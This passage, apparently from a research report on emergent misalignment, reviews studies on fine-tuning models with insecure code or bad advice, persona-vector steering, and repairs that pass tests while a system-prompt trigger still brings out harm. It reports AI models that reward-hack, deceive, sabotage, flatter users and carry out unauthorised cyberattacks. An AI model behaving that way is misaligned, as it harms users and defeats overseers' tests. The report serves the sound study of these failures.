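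OpenAI's features offer some evidence of how early such a warning could come. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Harmful answers appeared only when 75% of the examples were bad for insecure code, and at 25% for subtly wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when ordinary tests still showed no harmful answers. The feature also separated the harmful models from the harmless ones in every case the team examined. But the team had chosen it because it was active in models already known to be harmful, so it may miss a different kind of fault.

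Removing a harmful direction found in one model does not always make another model less harmful. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo 3.1 on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. Removing the medical copy's own harmful direction reduced its harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code copy increased them to 15.3%. A developer who used a direction from another model without testing the result could therefore make a model worse.

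*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested how well persona vectors limit a trait. Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Adding the trait's persona vector during training, so that the weights change less to fit the examples, and removing it afterwards kept replies coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Steering the model while it wrote reduced traits to below 6%, but the researchers tried this only on the original models, which showed much less of each trait to begin with. In one case it also made most replies incoherent.

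Steering also affected behaviour it was not meant to change. It mostly made the models safer, but steering a Llama model against sycophancy did not. Each result came from a single run, so the exact figures may not hold. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, leaves open whether its findings about persona vectors still hold after fine-tuning. A developer would therefore need to check these vectors again after each update.

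### Replications on other models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random starting points for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more harmful both times, while three other models did so once.

Models usually learned to write insecure code before their other answers deteriorated, so Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training early. On average, they kept 93% of what the models had learned about the task, with no significant increase in harmful answers. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because the model they studied kept improving at the task after its harmful answers began to increase. The two findings are compatible, but a developer who stops early gives up the last part of that improvement.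 Stopping early also requires a test that detects the increase in harmful answers, and an increase too small to be significant in 720 answers could still affect many users.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, including recent ones, on 13 training sets with content such as insecure code and bad advice. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training. A score of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing, and 1 means the behaviour became as frequent as possible. For example, if a model deceived in 60% of tests before training and 77% afterwards, the rate rose by 17 of a possible 40 percentage points, giving a score of 0.425.

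| Model | Average over eight behaviours | Deception alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, but this may not mean that newer models are safer. Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because of how it was trained. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers these weights bypassed the parts that combine information from different words. Ministral's high score is also uncertain. The model lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

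Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its rate of harmful answers, but their largest model had only 70 billion weights. After training on insecure code, their eight models gave harmful answers to the original eight questions at an average rate of 0.00. The original experiment therefore seems to work mainly on some very large models, whereas training on bad advice affects more models.

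The choice of AI judge also makes rates of harmful answers hard to compare. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the harmful share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as harmful. A rate of a few per cent after training on insecure code may therefore be partly due to the choice of judge, or to training on unusual text of any kind.

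### Repairs that hide the fault

Wang and colleagues found that training on a small amount of good data could reverse the harm. They trained a GPT-4o model that had become hostile after training on insecure code for 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers were harmful. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

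In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even better result. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 sound examples seemed to cure the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model harmful again. Much of the apparent cure had come from the length of the examples. This shows that a quick recovery may not protect a model against later bad training, though it does not refute OpenAI's result, which used another model and other data.

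A repaired model can also pass its tests while the fault remains. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the eight questions were harmful. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers added a system prompt to format answers as Python code. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

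The garden shop's test would probably miss such a fault. If 0.4% of replies to ordinary questions are harmful, a test of fifty questions will produce no harmful reply about four times in five. The shop would find the fault quickly if its questions resembled the bad training examples, but it cannot know what those were.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the bad training examples an instruction that explains the behaviour, such as telling the model to be malicious. The model should then learn to behave badly only when instructed to. Dubiński and colleagues found that this worked when they gave GPT-4.1 no system prompt, but several harmless system prompts brought the bad behaviour back, including one that called the model a truth-seeking AI.

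Training on a mixture or adding good data afterwards reduced the harm, even when the trigger was present. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction. At that rate, a chatbot with millions of users could still give thousands of bad replies a day if its system prompt contained the trigger.

### Safety training and the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that ordinary safety training can be fragile because it can act mainly on the first few words of a reply. A reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so training can make a model refuse by changing little more than the opening. If a reply doesn't open with a refusal, the rest may closely resemble that of a model without safety training. Later fine-tuning can also undo the protection by changing only those first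 few words.

The 2024 paper proposed limiting how far fine-tuning can change the opening words of a reply, which protects the existing safeguard but does not extend it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity often shows that a reply is harmful even as the model keeps writing it. This signal is clearest when a program inserts the marker that normally starts an assistant's reply, so an operator can insert it at any point to check for harm and stop the reply.

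*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages. Compared with a standard method, this made harmful text about three times less favoured on the study's measure, summed over whole replies in three models. Ordinary safety training usually has little effect beyond a reply's opening words, but this improvement continued well past them.

Migliarini and colleagues called Grok's safeguards "shallow", but they could judge only from its public replies. Making refusals last longer might not have prevented Grok's rude answers to acceptable questions.

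### Which public failures these results can explain

A chatbot's public failure can be a case of emergent misalignment only if it followed a change in the model's weights. That rules out Lee Luda's failure, which came from stored sentences, and almost certainly rules out Bing Chat's quarrels with users and BlenderBot 3's failures during its first weekend.

Among public chatbots, the closest match to emergent misalignment is GPT-4o after OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made it flatter users. But its training had rewarded replies that users liked, so the flattery may simply be what the model was trained to produce. To show emergent misalignment, OpenAI would have to find that the update also made GPT-4o worse in ways that users' ratings did not reward, such as writing insecure code.

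Chatbots may face a greater risk if companies keep retraining them on data from their use. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes experiments at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat in real programming exercises and then began to deceive and sabotage in other situations. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, reports that a Claude Opus model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks before they trained it to cheat. Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, also exploited flaws in its reward signal. There is no sign that its other behaviour got worse, but a company that tests only how well its assistant codes might not notice if it did.

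The experiments also bear on xAI's claim that its model was not at fault in July 2025. Dubiński and colleagues tested a system prompt that closely matches two of the instructions xAI blamed, which told Grok to reflect the tone of a post and not be afraid to offend. The prompt produced no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in copies trained on secure code, but it produced an especially high rate of harmful answers in copies trained on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious. Whether such instructions cause harm can therefore depend on how the model was trained. This does not show that Grok was badly trained, and the test questions did not include the hostile threads that Grok was reading.
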